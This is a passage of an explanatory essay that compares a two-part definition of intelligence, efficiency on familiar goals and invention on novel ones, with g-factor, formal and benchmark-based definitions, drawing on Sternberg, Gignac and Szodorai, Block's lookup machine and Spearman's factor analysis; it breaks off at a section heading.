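# Intelligence as efficiency on familiar goals and invention on novel ones, compared with benchmark-based definitions

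## What does the claim say?

Intelligence is the general word for what makes some people, animals and machines better than others at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s, but neither field has an agreed definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists and 18 from people who work on AI.

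Two themes recur in the entries, economy and novelty. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to reach goals. The psychologist Walter Bingham defined it in 1937 as the ability of an organism to solve new problems. A few entries include both themes. The psychologist George Stoddard listed seven marks of intelligent activity, including "economy" and "the emergence of originals".

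The two-part account defines intelligence as efficiency in reaching familiar goals, plus reasoning and invention in reaching novel ones.

The claim in this form has no single source, but similar ideas have been published, the closest of them in research on education. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) presents a graph with efficiency on the horizontal axis and innovation on the vertical axis. Highly efficient people quickly recall and accurately apply what they know, like a surgeon who has performed the same operation many times. Highly innovative people can rearrange their surroundings and their thinking to deal with a new kind of problem. The graph is about learning, so applying it to intelligence is a further step. The psychologist Robert Sternberg took something like that step in a theory of human intelligence that accommodates both parts of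 the claim.

Other writers separate the two halves or leave one out. The survey *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) gave researchers a list of possible criteria of intelligence, with solving problems in a familiar domain and handling novel tasks as separate items. Psychologists who study test scores use the term "fluid reasoning" for something close to the novel half. Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe it as solving problems in situations where acquired skill and knowledge are no help. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, leave out the familiar half. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceptual and cognitive means, and they classify skill at familiar tasks as achievement or expertise.

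### Goals, efficiency and invention

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about, and an agent is any person, animal or machine that acts. An agent can have a goal without wanting anything in the human sense. A chess program, for example, has the goal of winning because its programmers gave it that goal. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears use "problem" to mean a gap between the goal and the agent's present state.

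A familiar goal is one that the agent has reached before, or has been taught or trained to reach. A novel goal is one for which the agent has no practised or trained method. Whether a goal is familiar or novel depends on the agent and the time. Removing an appendix is familiar to an experienced surgeon but novel to a first-year medical student, until some years of training make it familiar. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears call this kind of practice "problem elimination", because it gives the agent a method before it meets the problem. It is hard for an examiner to establish that a goal is novel to a given agent.

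Efficiency is how much of a goal an agent achieves per unit of some stated resource:

efficiency = amount achieved ÷ amount of resource used

The resource may be time, energy, money, actions or data. Suppose two couriers each deliver 60 parcels. The first takes 6 hours and burns 12 litres of fuel, which is 10 parcels an hour and 5 a litre. The second takes 8 hours and burns 6 litres, which is 7.5 parcels an hour and 10 a litre. The first courier is more efficient with time and the second with fuel, so we can't say which is more efficient without naming the resource.

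The essay *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* divides an agent's power to reach its goals by the resources it uses, and explains why with a thought experiment. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could suddenly achieve far more goals, yet few people would say that the person had become more intelligent. Dividing by resources accounts for the gift, but it doesn't settle which resources to count. An expert's years of training before a task are also a resource, and including them would change many rankings.

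Invention is producing a method that reaches the goal and is new to the agent, even if others already know it. A pupil who works out unaided how to add the numbers from 1 to 100 in a few steps, rather than finding the trick in a book, has invented something in this sense. Reasoning, which here means drawing conclusions from what one already knows, is a common route to invention, but each can occur without the other. A rat that presses things at random may find the lever that opens its cage, and a detective may reason well and still find no way to catch the thief. The two-part account includes both reasoning and invention but doesn't specify how much credit either earns alone.

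### Old and new goals, known and unknown methods

The phrase "novel goal" conflates whether the agent has had the goal before with whether it has a method for reaching it. These can vary independently, which gives four cases.

| | Method known | Method unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Old goal** | A courier drives the usual route to a regular customer. | The bridge on the usual route is closed, no detour is marked, and the courier has to find another way to the same customer. |
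| **New goal** | The courier has a parcel for a street never visited before, and follows the map as always. | A customer wants a hive of live bees taken to a houseboat, and nobody at the firm has a procedure for it. |

The usual route clearly calls for efficiency and the beehive for invention. The unvisited street belongs with the familiar goals, even though it looks novel, because the courier's training covers any address on the map. Much of what people loosely call new is familiar in the same way. For example, a child who multiplies two numbers that nobody has set before is still doing routine multiplication.

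When the bridge is closed, the courier's goal is familiar because the courier has reached this customer hundreds of times, but it is also novel because no practised method still works. The one-sentence claim doesn't settle how to classify such cases, which are common. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears retell the story of some engineers who had an old goal, harvesting tomatoes undamaged, but lacked a method. They tried for a long time to design a mechanical picker that bruised less fruit, and made little progress until botanists suggested changing the tomato. The group ended up with a variety that had a thicker skin.

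Some definitions avoid the gap by requiring novelty in the conditions rather than the goal. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence as the ability to create new skills for achieving goals "under previously unknown conditions". A closed bridge is an unknown condition, so the courier's detour counts as intelligence. The two-part account could get the same result by calling a goal novel whenever the agent has no workable practised method for it, no matter how often the agent has reached it before. That would be a slightly odd use of the word "novel".

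Even then, the line between known and unknown methods is blurred. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears describe a study in which Samuel Wineburg gave historians problems from outside their specialism, about decisions that Abraham Lincoln made. The historians lacked the relevant knowledge, but they were much more likely than college students to notice when an assumption came from their own time rather than Lincoln's, and they researched the point. They had part of a method, as people probably do for most real problems. Efficiency and invention can also overlap. A courier who has a good route but looks for a shorter one is inventing for the sake of efficiency, and the account has no rule for which of the two should get the credit.

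### Definition, measure and test

A definition of intelligence is easy to confuse with a measure or a test of it. The definition states what intelligence is. A measure is a rule for turning what the definition describes into amounts or rankings. A test is a procedure that someone carries out on a particular occasion to get a score. For the efficiency half of the two-part account, the measure might be parcels delivered per hour, and the test might be a timed round on a set route on a Tuesday morning.

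Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar separation for the evaluation of AI systems, using a scheme from political science. They start with the loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a word and narrow it to an explicit definition, which must specify what to observe and how to combine the observations. They build instruments, such as question sets and scoring rules, only after this step, and then apply them to get numbers. The scheme separates arguments about concepts from arguments about instruments. If test questions have leaked, the problem is with the instrument, and new questions may fix it. New questions won't settle the objection that practised skill is not intelligence at all, because that is a disagreement with the definition.

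Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so psychologists treat it as a construct, a quantity they infer from patterns in behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe a construct as an attribute that psychologists assume people have and expect to show up in test results. In one of their examples, an experimenter can easily record the hours since an animal last ate, but a theorist who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food will not equate those hours with hunger, because they leave out how much energy the animal has used since.

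A construct can also remain in use after psychologists stop relying on the evidence that first supported its test. Psychologists originally trusted Alfred Binet's scale, the forerunner of the IQ test, because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. Cronbach and Meehl write that by 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would keep the score and ask what was holding back the child's schoolwork or distorting the teachers' judgement.

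The alternative is to define intelligence as whatever the test measures. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), the commentator Mike Brock reads the sentence as conceding "the whole game", which is more than Boring intended.

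Boring then began extending his definition. Because people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on the next, he inferred a "common factor" and compared it to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. That is efficiency with time as the resource, so part of the two-part account was already present in 1923. But Boring did not count professional knowledge and skill as intelligence. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, and he inferred that they had gained their competence relatively late.

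Boring's remark still has defenders. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) compares an IQ score to the Dow Jones index, which summarises share prices without causing them. If memory, language and other abilities strengthen one another as a child grows, with no single cause behind them all, then a test total is just a useful summary, and "intelligence" can only mean whatever goes into it. The argument depends on that account of development being right. Another drawback is that swapping one subtest for another changes what the word means.

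### The rivals, and how to judge between them

Three kinds of definition compete with the two-part account. Theorists of the general factor, or g, identify intelligence with the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Formal goal-achievement definitions, of which Legg and Hutter's is the best known, equate intelligence with an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and express that ability in a formula. Benchmark-based definitions equate intelligence with scores on a specified set of tests, typically benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems.

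No dictionary or experiment can show that one of these definitions is correct. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought it was a mistake to ask whether a definition is correct when the concept starts out vague. He called replacing a vague concept with a sharper one explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* lists his four criteria for judging the result, all of them matters of degree: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

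Similarity means that the new concept should fit most of the cases in which people used the old one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which would be exact and simple but unrelated to what anyone means by the word. A definition can depart somewhat from ordinary use if that makes it more useful. Zoologists, for example, stopped classing whales as fish because the narrower class was more useful to them. The two-part account fits ordinary use fairly well, since people praise both the mechanic who fixes a common fault in minutes and the one who improvises a repair without the right part. It fits less well for a pocket calculator, which is extremely efficient at arithmetic but which few people would call intelligent.

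The account's main weakness is that it is inexact. It must specify which resource efficiency is measured in, how to treat the case of the closed bridge, and how to weigh efficiency against invention. Legg and Hutter set a stricter standard than Carnap did. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they ask for a definition that does not depend on particular senses, goals or hardware, and that is ideally formal, objective and usable as a practical test.

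A fruitful concept helps scientists state general laws and connect one field with another, as temperature did once physicists had tied it to the motion of molecules. For a definition of intelligence, a reasonable check is whether an agent's intelligence under the definition predicts its performance on tasks nobody has tested it on yet. This check requires evidence rather than argument about words. Carnap ranks simplicity last and uses it only to choose between definitions that do about equally well on the other criteria, so having two parts where a rival has one is a minor fault. The criteria also leave plenty of room for judgement. Chen applies them to six existing definitions, finds all of them inadequate, and favours a new one that combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions.

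Carnap's main example, probability, suggests a difficulty for the two-part account. According to Chen, Carnap found that scholars used the word to mean both how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis and how often something happens in the long run. He concluded that no broader concept covered both, and that people who argued over the right definition were often discussing different things. The same might be true of "intelligence". If so, efficiency on familiar goals and invention on novel ones would each deserve a separate definition, and anyone who wants to call both "intelligence" would have to explain why practised skill counts.

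## Is skill at familiar goals part of intelligence?

Robert Sternberg's *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence* (1984) is the closest published precursor of the two-part account. The theory has three parts. The contextual part defines intelligent behaviour as purposively adapting to the surroundings that matter in a person's life, changing them, or leaving them for better ones. The componential part lists the mental processes behind such behaviour, including planning, carrying out the plan, checking the result and learning. The experiential part concerns how much practice the person has had with a task, and it contains both halves of the two-part account. Sternberg (1986), in *Lecture 3*, describes these as the ability to deal with new kinds of tasks and situations and the ability to make information processing automatic.

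Processing becomes automatic when it no longer takes deliberate thought, a change Sternberg calls automatization. A six-year-old sounds out a word letter by letter, while an adult just reads it.

### Why Sternberg joined novelty to practice

Sternberg's argument depends on mental resources such as attention being limited, so that familiar and novel tasks compete for them. A learner driver who has to think about the clutch and the mirrors has little attention left for a cyclist who swerves. A year later the clutch takes no thought, and the driver can watch the cyclist. Coping well with a new task also helps to make it automatic, because someone who finds a workable method early can start practising it sooner.

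Practised skill is useful because it frees attention for new tasks, but that doesn't quite make it part of intelligence. A good night's sleep also leaves a driver with more attention for cyclists, and we don't count sleep as part of intelligence. Sternberg must also assume that making processing automatic is itself a mental ability that varies between people. The 1984 theory includes that assumption but doesn't explain how practice makes processing automatic, or how much the freed attention helps with any particular new task.

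Sternberg's theory also differs slightly from the two-part account because it credits the ability to automatize a skill. Suppose two pianists play a piece equally fluently, one after a week of practice and the other after a year. Unless the two-part account counts practice as a resource, it ranks them equally, because they are equally efficient at a familiar goal. In Sternberg's theory, the pianist who needed only a week has shown more ability to automatize.

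Sternberg and Gastel (1989), in *If dancers ate their shoes*, suggest that tasks of intermediate novelty may be good measures of intelligence. A page of calculus won't separate bright six-year-olds from the rest, because none of them has any relevant knowledge to reason with. A sum that everyone has drilled for years won't reveal much reasoning either, though it may show whose arithmetic has become automatic.

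### How the theory did in tests

Sternberg and Joyce Gastel tested the novelty half on 60 Yale undergraduates. Each student solved 216 short verbal problems, half of which came with a premise to accept as true. Some premises were familiar facts, such as that chalk is used for writing, and others were false, such as that sparrows play hopscotch. In one problem, students had to complete "eye is to blinding as hand is to...". The right answer was normally "numbing", but the false premise that the hand is the organ of hearing changed it to "deafening".

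False premises that were relevant to the answer made the problems harder. The average time for a correct answer rose from 4.36 to 5.61 seconds, and the error rate rose from 5.1% to 12.7%. Students who did well on standard reasoning tests tended to make fewer errors on the problems. Reasoning scores correlated with errors at −0.45 for problems with a premise and −0.36 for problems without one, and with response times at −0.39 and −0.31, respectively. Sternberg and Gastel conclude that the more unusual problems are better measures of reasoning.

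The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Gaps of 0.08 or 0.09 are small for a sample of 60. Half of the premises were familiar facts, so the comparison does not separate the effect of novelty from that of the extra work of handling any premise.

The experiment did produce slight evidence of automatization. A true and relevant premise helped students with two of the three kinds of problem, but it slowed them down on analogies, from 3.61 to 3.91 seconds. Sternberg and Gastel offer two explanations. Yale students may solve easy analogies almost automatically, so that reading a premise interrupts them, or they may take longer to judge whether a premise is relevant because almost any premise might bear on an analogy. But the experiment didn't measure how quickly each student had made analogies automatic, or whether those who had done so faster were more intelligent in any other way.

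The larger tests used the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test, which dates from 1993. By then Sternberg had organized the theory around analytical, creative and practical abilities, with creative ability including the response to novelty. *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2005) describes the test's 12 subtests, four for each ability. In one creative subtest, students learn an invented arithmetic operation called "flix", which works differently depending on whether the first number is larger than, smaller than or equal to the second. In a practical subtest, they plan routes on a map of an entertainment park. Each ability also has an essay, and for the creative one students describe the ideal school.

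Sternberg's group gave the full test to 326 high-school students and ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed set of abilities reproduces the correlations between subtests. The analysis supported three uncorrelated abilities. Sternberg, Castejón and colleagues (2001) then compared several models in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test*, using only the multiple-choice questions and data from 3,278 students in the United States, Finland and Spain. A single general factor fitted those data relatively poorly. The best model had the same three abilities, but they were correlated.

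Other psychologists interpreted the results differently. Nathan Brody reanalysed the published data in 2003 and argued that the three scores overlap substantially with one another and with general intelligence. Sternberg replied in the same journal, and Brody answered with *What Sternberg should have concluded* (2003). In *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (STAT) as a measure of academic achievement*, Koke and Vernon (2003) point out that data from Sternberg's own group had already shown that the test correlated with conventional measures of intelligence.

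Sternberg attributes at least some of the overlap to the format of the questions. In the 326-student study, multiple-choice subtests correlated substantially with one another whatever ability they were supposed to measure, and much less with the essays. He thinks the three abilities were uncorrelated because the study included essays, and he recommends adding other formats to multiple choice when measuring creative and practical ability. This is a reasonable point about method, but it weakens the case for three independent abilities, because their independence then depends on including essays.

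*The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (Level-H) is a Measure of g* (2014) supports Brody's view. A modified model with one general factor fitted the scores better than a model with a general factor above the three abilities. The three abilities explained more of the variation in college grades than the general factor did (22% against 14%), but three predictors normally do better than one on the data used to fit them. The gap would be stronger evidence if it also appeared in a new sample.

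None of the 12 subtests measures automatization. The dispute is about whether creative and practical abilities are distinct from general intelligence, and resolving it would not necessarily settle whether practised skill belongs in the definition.

Sternberg's studies of practical intelligence address that question more directly. They measure tacit knowledge, which people need to work effectively in a particular setting but which nobody explicitly teaches them. Sternberg reports that tests of tacit knowledge predict job performance at least as well as conventional intelligence tests. In research on military leadership with 562 participants, tacit knowledge about leading soldiers predicted how effective others rated them, and a conventional intelligence test did not. If a good definition helps with prediction, this favours including practised skill. But a test of tacit knowledge for business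 managers also failed to predict the military ratings, so the test that did predict them may have measured something quite specific to the army.

Researchers working with Sternberg also tested whether 85 schoolchildren in a Kenyan village could identify herbal medicines and knew what each one treats and how much to take. The task was familiar to the children, who use the medicines about once a week on themselves or others. Their scores did not correlate with scores on an abstract reasoning test, and correlated negatively with vocabulary scores. The researchers explained this by suggesting that some families put their effort into local knowledge and others into school. Sternberg counts the knowledge of medicines as practical intelligence that ordinary tests miss. Someone who thinks practised knowledge isn't intelligence would also expect it not to correlate with abstract reasoning, so the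 result doesn't show which view is right.

### The case for leaving practised skill out

Gignac and Szodorai, by contrast, exclude skill at familiar goals, defining intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. The definition covers what people can do at best rather than what they usually do, because people with high test scores don't always use their ability in daily life. Their version for testing requires a new task, the same instructions for everyone, and answers that experts agree are right or wrong. For AI systems, they keep the definition but replace human perception and thought with computation.

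They divide the practised skill that they leave out into achievement and expertise. Achievement is what someone has accomplished in a field through instruction or practice, such as passing the bar examination. Expertise is mastery of a field after long practice. A law student who has revised for months has seen the material before, so the exam can't be a test of intelligence under their definition.

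One of their reasons is that practising one task rarely improves performance on others. In the studies they review, people who practised a reasoning test improved their scores without getting better at reasoning. If practised skill were part of intelligence, people could become more intelligent by rehearsing a single puzzle, which sounds wrong.

Gignac and Szodorai also use statistics to distinguish intelligence from achievement. Intelligence and school achievement share less than half of their variance, and intelligence predicts a wider range of life outcomes than any particular achievement does. The figure for shared variance doesn't prove much, because the broad abilities they group together as human intelligence also share less than half of their variance. They report that these abilities typically correlate at about 0.60 to 0.65, which is a shared variance of 36% to 42%. The argument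 from prediction is better, although it compares a broad set of mental tests with one achievement at a time. It would be fairer to compare the tests with an equally broad set of achievements.

Their distinction also depends on who supplied the method. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of blocks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. A person tested on it gets the rules but no strategy. Gignac and Szodorai contrast this with the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, an AI system from 2004 that, by their description, solved the puzzle with the help of algorithms its programmer had provided for organising the problem. They therefore consider its success closer to achievement. In 2024 they judged most AI systems similarly, because developers often trained them on problems like those in the tests. That judgment applies to the systems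 of that time. A system that solved a problem nobody had solved before would do much better under the same definition.

Most of Gignac and Szodorai's complaints about rival definitions concern novelty. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines intelligence partly as achieving complex goals in complex environments. Gignac and Szodorai object that neither this definition nor Legg and Hutter's requires the goals to be new. They add that Legg and Hutter don't specify that the ability is a maximum, or what kind of process produces it. François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Gignac and Szodorai accept that his definition has the advantage of including generalisation, but they consider it too narrow because learning is only one of many human mental abilities.

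Gignac and Szodorai think definitions based on adaptation are too broad. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. They like the part about insufficient knowledge, which implies novelty, but they note that skin adapts to sunlight by tanning and that birds migrate partly by instinct. Tanning is a weak objection to Sternberg, who wrote in 1984 of purposive adaptation, because skin has no purposes. Migration is a harder case, because a bird does seem to be trying to get somewhere.

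Vocabulary is a problem for Gignac and Szodorai's own definition. They use a question on the meaning of "ambiguous" to illustrate how an intelligence test should score answers, but a person can answer it only if they have already learned the word. The model of human abilities they recommend also includes general knowledge, reading and even mathematical achievement. They could reply that the question is new to the person even though the word is not. But exam questions are usually new too, so this would readmit much of the school achievement that their definition excludes.

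Sternberg had by then gone much further in the opposite direction. Sternberg, Grigorenko and Ferrari (2004), in *Giftedness and Expertise*, argue that ability tests and achievement tests both measure developing expertise, their term for the continuing process of gaining and consolidating the skills needed to master a field. Vocabulary and arithmetic questions test what people should have learned a few years earlier. Even puzzles made of abstract shapes draw on practice with geometric symbols, which Western schools provide. Psychologists usually give an ability test first and look at grades later, which makes ability look like the cause. Sternberg and colleagues note that achievement tests could equally be used to predict ability scores, and the correlation would be the same.

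A correlation doesn't show which variable affects the other. No test is free of earlier learning, but that doesn't mean all tests depend on it equally. A student who has seen abstract shapes before may still have to work out how to solve a new puzzle that uses them, while one who has memorised the answer key can answer without working anything out.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses using only stored answers. Its programmers write down and store every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. When a judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After the judge responds, it finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would converse as sensibly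 as its programmers, but Block thought it about as intelligent as a toaster, because all the intelligence in the conversation was theirs.

Block used his machine to attack the idea that intelligence is just a capacity to behave sensibly, but it is also a good test of whether practised skill counts. The machine faces no novel goals during its hour of conversation, because its makers have stored a response to everything. Under Gignac and Szodorai's definition, it has therefore shown no intelligence, which is also Block's conclusion. However, a judge who didn't know about the stored responses would think the questions were new to the machine and give it full marks. To apply the definition, the judge has to know the machine's history as well as its answers.

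Under Sternberg's 1984 theory, too, the machine has little intelligence. It never adapts to anything new, and it has never made a process automatic, since its programmers built it in its final state. It counts as more intelligent under the two-part account because it reaches an enormous number of familiar goals, and it does so extremely efficiently if it searches quickly and time is the only resource that counts.

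Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, imagines a similar book, with instructions for achieving any goal a person could have. It contains proofs of mathematical conjectures, ways to beat the stock market, and advice for a rainy Wednesday after a break-up. Vastola disagrees with Block and considers the book obviously intelligent. He then asks why nobody worries about such books. Part of his answer is that they can't exist, because one wouldn't fit in the observable universe even with each page written on a single atom.

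Block's machine has the same problem. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the judge has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn and takes 30 turns in the hour. The machine would then have to store 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different sequences of remarks. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store ten billion sequences.

For this reason Vastola defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals under constraints. The constraints include time, energy and memory, as well as how much an agent can learn from a reasonable amount of experience. They affect what kind of method an agent can use. One of his examples is adding two-digit numbers. There are 90 such numbers, from 10 to 99, so a table of all the sums needs 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries. A child who learns the 100 sums of single digits and the rule for carrying doesn't need the table. For five-digit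 numbers the table grows to 8.1 billion entries, but the same 100 sums and rule are still enough. Using the rule saves memory, but it takes longer than looking up an answer and leaves more room for mistakes.

The child can also add two numbers that nobody has ever set before. A limit on memory thus connects the two halves of the claim, because an agent that can't store every answer has to use methods that also work on cases it hasn't met. If the two-part account counts storage as a resource, Block's machine is extremely inefficient rather than extremely efficient, and the account no longer implies that it is intelligent.

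That may not satisfy Block. His argument concerns what the word "intelligence" means, so he only needs the machine to be conceivable. And in a small enough field, a lookup table is practical. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions, and a phone can easily store the best move for each one. A program that looks up its moves never loses, uses hardly any time or memory, and doesn't seem intelligent at all. A limit on resources rules out the giant table only because conversation is so varied. Under the two-part account, either the noughts and crosses program is slightly intelligent or efficiency in such a narrow field must count for very little.

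### An expert in one field

Two college students, known in research as SF and DD, are examples of narrow skill. A typical adult can repeat a list of about seven digits after hearing it once. As Gignac and Szodorai recount, about 250 hours of practice brought DD to 68 digits and SF to 82, and another 350 hours brought DD to 106. Such gains tend to be limited to the kind of material practiced. In a separate study, people who trained on digits didn't improve with letters, and those who trained on digits they saw didn't improve with digits they heard.

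Gignac and Szodorai consider this expertise, and hold that DD was no more intelligent when repeating 106 digits than when repeating seven. Under the two-part account, the skill counts toward DD's intelligence, because repeating digits had become a familiar goal that DD reached extremely well. Sternberg and colleagues would also count it, but not toward intelligence in general. They hold that expertise is largely specific to its field, and that what people call intelligence is itself a form of developing expertise.

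Most experts are less narrow than DD. A surgeon might be fast at removing an appendix and ordinary at everything else. Usually the speed just saves time. But if the appendix is in an unusual place, a surgeon who can do the routine steps without much thought has attention left to work out what to do, as Sternberg's theory predicts, while a novice would be busy with the instruments. Gignac and Szodorai could accept this and still say that the practice helped the surgeon's intelligence work without being part of it. They already cite evidence that prior knowledge helps people learn new tasks.

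Counting hours of practice narrows the disagreement, because it separates people who needed many hours to acquire a skill from those who needed few. If DD started from the typical seven digits, the first 250 hours added 61 digits, or about one every four hours, and the next 350 added 38, or about one every nine. SF learned faster than DD, gaining 75 digits in the first 250 hours. Chollet makes a related point when he argues that enough practice can produce skill at almost any task.

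The model of human abilities that Gignac and Szodorai recommend allows this comparison, because it includes learning efficiency, which is how much time and effort a person needs to store new information. They could therefore treat how quickly SF and DD learned as a sign of intelligence, while still classing the recall of 106 digits as expertise.

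## How does the theory of a general factor explain familiar and novel tasks?

The theory of a general factor starts from a pattern in test scores, whereas the two-part account starts from what an agent can do. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists express the strength of this tendency as a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

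In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman examined boys at a preparatory school. He used their class rankings in Classics, French, English and mathematics, a ranking of their musical ability, and his own test of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. He adjusted the class rankings for age so that older boys wouldn't rank higher merely for being older. All the correlations between these measures were positive. Oddly, musical ability correlated more closely with Classics (0.63) than with the pitch test (0.40).

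Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all depend, to varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". His evidence was thin by modern standards, since the school group had 33 boys and the main results on pitch came from the 22 who took music lessons. But psychologists have since found positive correlations in almost every large set of mental tests.

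### Extracting a factor from four tests

A factor is a hypothetical quantity that would account for the correlations. Suppose that each boy has some amount of a single quantity, g, and that his marks in each subject depend partly on g and partly on something peculiar to that subject. A subject's correlation with g is called its loading. If g is the only thing that two subjects share, the correlation between them must equal the product of their loadings:

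correlation of A with B = loading of A × loading of B

Spearman's four school subjects had the following correlations. The bottom row gives approximate loadings, worked out from the numbers above it.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| **French** | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **English** | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 |
| **Mathematics** | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |
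| **Loading on g** | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The loadings can be calculated from the correlations among three subjects at a time. For Classics, its correlation with French is multiplied by its correlation with English, then divided by the correlation between French and English. The French and English loadings cancel, leaving the square of the Classics loading: 0.83 × 0.78 ÷ 0.67 = 0.97. Using French and mathematics instead gives 0.87, and using English and mathematics gives 0.85. The three values average 0.90, and the square root of that, 0.95, is the Classics loading. Statistical software estimates loadings with more refined methods.

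We can check the loadings by multiplying those of any two subjects to predict their correlation. For French and English, the prediction is 0.86 × 0.81 = 0.70, and the actual correlation is 0.67. All six predictions are within about 0.03 of the actual correlations, so a single factor describes this small table well. Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with g, which is 90% for Classics and 59% for mathematics. The average across these subjects is 72%, but it is usually nearer half in larger and more varied sets of tests.

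A single general factor often can't explain all the correlations between tests. Spearman himself compared two Latin exercises with two French ones at the same school. He calculated that what the Latin pair had in common overlapped by only 74% with what the French pair had in common, so the exercises in each language also shared something unrelated to g. Later psychologists, who had many more tests to compare, kept finding clusters of tests that shared something besides g. Verbal tests, for example, correlate with one another more strongly than their loadings on g predict. To account for these clusters, psychologists added factors between g and the individual tests.

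### Fluid and crystallised ability

The most influential of these intermediate factors came from Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who had worked with Spearman. In the early 1940s he proposed splitting general ability into fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the missing shape in an abstract pattern. Crystallised ability is the use of acquired knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary. One reason for separating them is that scores on fluid tests tend to fall from early adulthood onwards, while vocabulary holds up well into old age.

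Cattell explained the correlation between fluid and crystallized ability by suggesting that people use fluid ability to learn. A child who works out rules quickly will learn more grammar and arithmetic from the same lessons than a slower classmate, and years later will know more. How much people learn also depends on schooling, interest and time, so two children with equal fluid ability can end up with very different knowledge. If Cattell was right, then in the two-part account, ability with novel problems comes first and produces much of people's later ability with familiar ones. Studies that have followed children for years have produced conflicting results on how strongly early fluid ability predicts later growth in knowledge.

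Cattell's student John Horn added more broad abilities to the list, but never accepted a general factor above them. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three levels, with the general factor, g, at the top. Psychologists later merged the two schemes into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy. Its bottom level has dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling, and its middle level has roughly ten broad ones, including fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge, working memory and visual processing. Horn's objection remains a minority view. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with Spearman's general intelligence at the top.

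Processing speed, which is how fast someone does simple mental tasks, is another broad ability on the middle level. In a typical test, people cross out every letter A on a page. In *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities*, the psychologist Phillip Ackerman (1989) reports testing 86 students at the University of Minnesota on four reasoning tests and three tests of speed at simple clerical tasks. The reasoning tests correlated with one another at 0.37 on average, and so did the speed tests, but the average correlation between a reasoning test and a speed test was only 0.22. All twelve of those correlations were positive, as g theorists would expect, but their lower average shows why speed is treated as a separate ability from reasoning. The figures would probably be higher in the general population, because students at one university differ less than people at large.

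### Where the two-part account fits

Fluid ability is the closest match to invention on novel goals in the two-part account, but fluid tests cover only a narrow kind of novelty. The examiner builds the puzzles from a small stock of rules, already knows the answer, and often prints it among five or six options. Solving a puzzle means finding a rule that someone else put there. The botanists who suggested changing the tomato instead of the picking machine had to come up with that idea without a list of options.

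The hierarchy includes producing ideas among the narrow abilities that concern how fluently people retrieve things from memory. In one common test, people list as many uses for a brick as they can think of in a few minutes. Standard IQ tests rarely include such tasks, so an IQ score contains little information about invention. Even a long list of uses wouldn't show that someone could devise a method that reaches a particular goal, as the two-part account requires.

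Crystallised ability is the knowledge a person has gained from past learning. It relates to familiar goals, but it differs from efficiency in achieving them. On an untimed vocabulary test, someone who defines a word in two seconds gets the same mark as someone who takes twenty. Two surgeons can know equally well how to remove an appendix, even if one takes twice as long and uses twice as much donated blood.

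Processing speed is a better match in one respect, because it measures work per unit of time. But its tests use tasks that almost anyone can do at the first attempt, whereas a familiar goal is often one that took the agent years to master. Time is also the only resource the tests measure, and nothing in the hierarchy corresponds to doing a practised job with little fuel or money. To find out how g relates to efficiency at familiar goals, psychologists have to give people a new task, let them practise until it is familiar, and see whether and how the correlation between g and performance changes.

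### Ackerman's practice experiments

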